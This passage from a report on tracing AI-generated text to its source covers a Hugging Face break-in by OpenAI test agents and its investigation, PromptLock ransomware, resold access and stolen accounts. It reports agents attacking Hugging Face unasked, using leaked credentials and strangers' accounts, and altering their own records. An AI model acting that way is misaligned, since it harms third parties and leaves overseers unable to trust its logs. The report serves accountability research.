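| July 13 | The intruder lost its access to Hugging Face's systems |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announced the break-in |
| July 17 | OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data |
| July 19 | A monitoring tool at OpenAI raised an alert about unusual activity on its own network |
| July 20 | The two companies compared their evidence |
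| July 21 | OpenAI publicly named its models as the source |

On July 20, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account on another company's service. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), citing OpenAI's conference talk, reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face to have the credentials revoked and learned that they had already been revoked. OpenAI later specified in its technical report that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after the break-in.

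This alone left room for doubt, because two unrelated intruders can steal the same password. But Hugging Face's records also contained the address of an OpenAI server and the same outside storage account, and all three together were very unlikely to be a coincidence. OpenAI could then confirm the connection from the agents' transcripts.

The companies found the source about a week after the intrusion ended, while Gilead waited more than five months for Safe Chain to name its supplier of fake HIV medicine. But the discovery depended heavily on luck. OpenAI's alert concerned its own network, and the company saw no connection with Hugging Face until it asked about the credentials. If the agents had left no files behind, Hugging Face might still have been looking for an outside hacker. OpenAI (2026) said in its July 21 statement that its security team discovered the activity internally. That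 is true of the activity on OpenAI's network, but it leaves out how the company learned that Hugging Face was a victim.

### What the investigators could reconstruct

Two staff members of METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, then spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes two sets of records: a copy of an improvised message board where the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording what one agent did and reasoned.

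OpenAI found most of these transcripts with a text search. The agents had used one folder as their message board and begun nearly every message with "zz", so the company searched its logs for the folder's name followed by those letters. The search returned 1,196 transcripts. Generation logs rarely contain such a label, because people who misuse a chatbot don't normally mark their prompts.

To test whether the collection was complete, the investigators then picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one. They concluded from this that agents in the collection accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. About 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. Around 95% of the agents were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol.

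Testing a sample like this would be useful for log searches in general. A provider that reports "no match" could plant texts in its log, search for them, and report how many the search found.

Most transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity, and they gave no times for individual actions. The investigators estimated these times and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI supplied. Some agents had also altered entries in their own records. The three investigators had far too much text to read themselves, so they left most of it to AI agents, which they caught making errors.

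The investigators also depended on OpenAI for the data, since they could ask for more but could not search the company's systems themselves. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, chosen by keyword, and provided the larger set after they pointed out the limitations. The extra data substantially changed their report. If they had stopped after the first visit, they would have published a less complete account without knowing how much was missing.

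Unlike the other cases, this one did not trace back to a user. OpenAI's staff had started the test, and nobody had asked the agents to attack Hugging Face. The investigators could identify individual agents by the names the agents had given themselves, but knowing the provider was enough to establish whose systems were responsible.

### PromptLock: a known model and no log

In 2025, ESET reported what it called the first known AI-powered ransomware. Its researchers had found versions of the program on VirusTotal, a site where people upload suspicious files for scanning, and named it PromptLock. ESET could tell that the program locally ran gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI.

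OpenAI had made the model, but the program's requests never reached OpenAI's servers, so nobody had a log to search. Knowing the model did little to show who wrote the program, just as knowing the make of a tablet press does little to show who made a fake tablet. Watermarks and signposts would not have helped much either, since they identify a provider or a model, and the researchers already knew both.

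The program's creators came forward within about a week. Security Boulevard's *NYU Scientists Develop, ESET Detects First AI-Powered Ransomware* (2025) reports that a group of New York University academics, who had built the program as a research prototype, contacted ESET. According to iTnews' *Academic researchers created AI-powered "PromptLock" ransomware*, they had uploaded it to VirusTotal during routine testing without marking it as academic work.

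iTnews also reports that ESET had taken the program for the work of criminals. ESET's own account was more careful. It had not seen PromptLock in real attacks and thought that it was a proof of concept or unfinished work, which was right.

The identification seems reliable, because the researchers had the prototype and a study describing it. But it depended entirely on the researchers wanting to clear up a misunderstanding. Criminals would have had no reason to get in touch, so ESET would have needed other evidence, such as details of who had uploaded the files.

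### Comparing the four cases

| | ChatGPT warrant | OpenAI's February 2026 report | Hugging Face break-in | PromptLock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where the output turned up | In an undercover chat | On social media, after OpenAI had seen the accounts | In the victim's security records | On VirusTotal |
| How investigators found the provider | The suspect mentioned it | The provider began the inquiry | Both companies held the same credentials and account name | No provider was involved |
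| What they searched the log by | Text of a prompt and replies | Account activity | A folder name in the agents' messages | No log existed |
| What led to a person | Not public | Prompts, habits and public posts, but no published name | No user was involved | The authors came forward |
| How sure the result was | High for the account | High for text copied word for word, lower for who was behind it | Very high | High |

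In each of these cases, the investigators already knew the provider or learned it from something other than the text. No one found a name by searching several providers' logs for an unknown text. The results were most certain where they had a rare string to compare, such as a stolen credential or an unusual prompt. Scam emails and fake reviews consist of ordinary prose, which gives investigators much less to compare.

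### Models that anyone can run

Log search can't trace the outputs of open-weight models because they never enter the logs, just as medicines sold on unauthorised websites never pass through the European pharmacy scanners. Open-weight models are also close behind the best closed models, with a gap of about three months in December 2026 according to Sebastian Raschka's calculation. Someone with suitable hardware can therefore do privately much of what only a provider's customers could do a few months earlier.

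The user whom OpenAI linked to Chinese law enforcement claimed that teams in one province had tried the open-weight models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5 on their own machines. OpenAI could not confirm this, but it had caught earlier users from China trying to set up such models to monitor social media.

Text from an open-weight model may still have a log. The largest of these models need expensive machines, so many people use them through a hosting company, which can keep records like any other provider. The log is missing only when people run the model themselves. An amateur blackmailer will probably use a hosting company and leave a record there, while a state agency has the money to run its own model. An investigator who knows that a text came from an open-weight model should therefore ask the hosting companies before giving up.

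### Resold access

A reseller buys access to a model and passes other people's requests through its own account. Many do this openly, such as firms that build apps on a provider's API. Others could sell to people the provider refuses to serve. For example, OpenAI does not allow access from Russia, and the users in the August case got around this with VPNs. A reseller in another country would have worked just as well.

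Suppose a reseller has 3,000 customers and sends all their requests through one account. The police match a scam email to an entry in the provider's log, which shows that the email was generated at 14:32:07 on a Tuesday. The provider can name only the reseller. If the reseller recorded which customer sent a request at that second, the police can continue, even if the reseller kept no text. If it recorded nothing, the search ends with 3,000 possible customers.

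The provider's deletion schedule limits only the first step, because the provider can preserve the entry once it has found it. The remaining steps depend on what records the reseller keeps. Unlike an American drug wholesaler, a reseller of AI access can protect its customers by keeping no records. If it buys from another reseller, the police need records from both.

If one customer's requests in the log all concern the same invented law firm, an analyst may be able to separate them from other customers' requests and search them for names, places or bank details.

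### Stolen accounts

The agents that attacked Hugging Face also used accounts belonging to people who had nothing to do with OpenAI's test. OpenAI counted four such accounts, each on a different service, with login details that had already leaked onto the public internet. One was the storage account that appeared in Hugging Face's records, so an investigator who blamed the account holder would have accused a victim.

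The same can happen with a chatbot account. If a thief uses someone's ChatGPT login to write threats, the log will show the owner's name and payment card. A passport check at sign-up makes this worse, because the account looks more trustworthy than it is.

The clues that OpenAI used to locate its users can also show that an account was stolen. If the owner has written in English from Leeds every evening for two years, and the prompts behind the threats were written in another language, at four in the morning, on a device the account had never used, someone else probably wrote them. This comparison needs months of the owner's earlier activity. A provider that deletes everything after 30 days protects the owner's privacy but may lose the evidence that would clear the owner.

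### Text assembled from several tools

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that the people the company bans increasingly appear to use several models for one project. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes a Russian operation that had ChatGPT write prompts for videos and then made the videos with other companies' tools. OpenAI's log would contain the prompt but not the video. The video company's log might contain both, in which case an investigator could use the shared prompt to connect the accounts at the two companies.

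Mixed text is harder to trace. Suppose four paragraphs of a ten-paragraph article come from ChatGPT, three from another model and three from a person. The whole article may not be close to any entry in either log. Searching for each paragraph separately works better, and 100 words is long enough for the search method that Krishna and colleagues tested. But, as with asking many detectors, every extra search adds a chance of error. At a false positive rate of 1% each, ten searches could wrongly match up to 10% of unrelated texts.

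Some of the text may come from people who don't know what they are working on. In October 2026 OpenAI reported on a Russian operation that had set up a fake research organisation, the Social Research Center, and recruited staff in Latin America (OpenAI, *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*). Much of what the centre published seems to have been original research that these staff did in good faith (Antoniuk 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). Tracing one of these studies to its author would have led to an honest researcher. The operators behind the centre were easier to find through their ChatGPT accounts, which they had used for other parts of the campaign.
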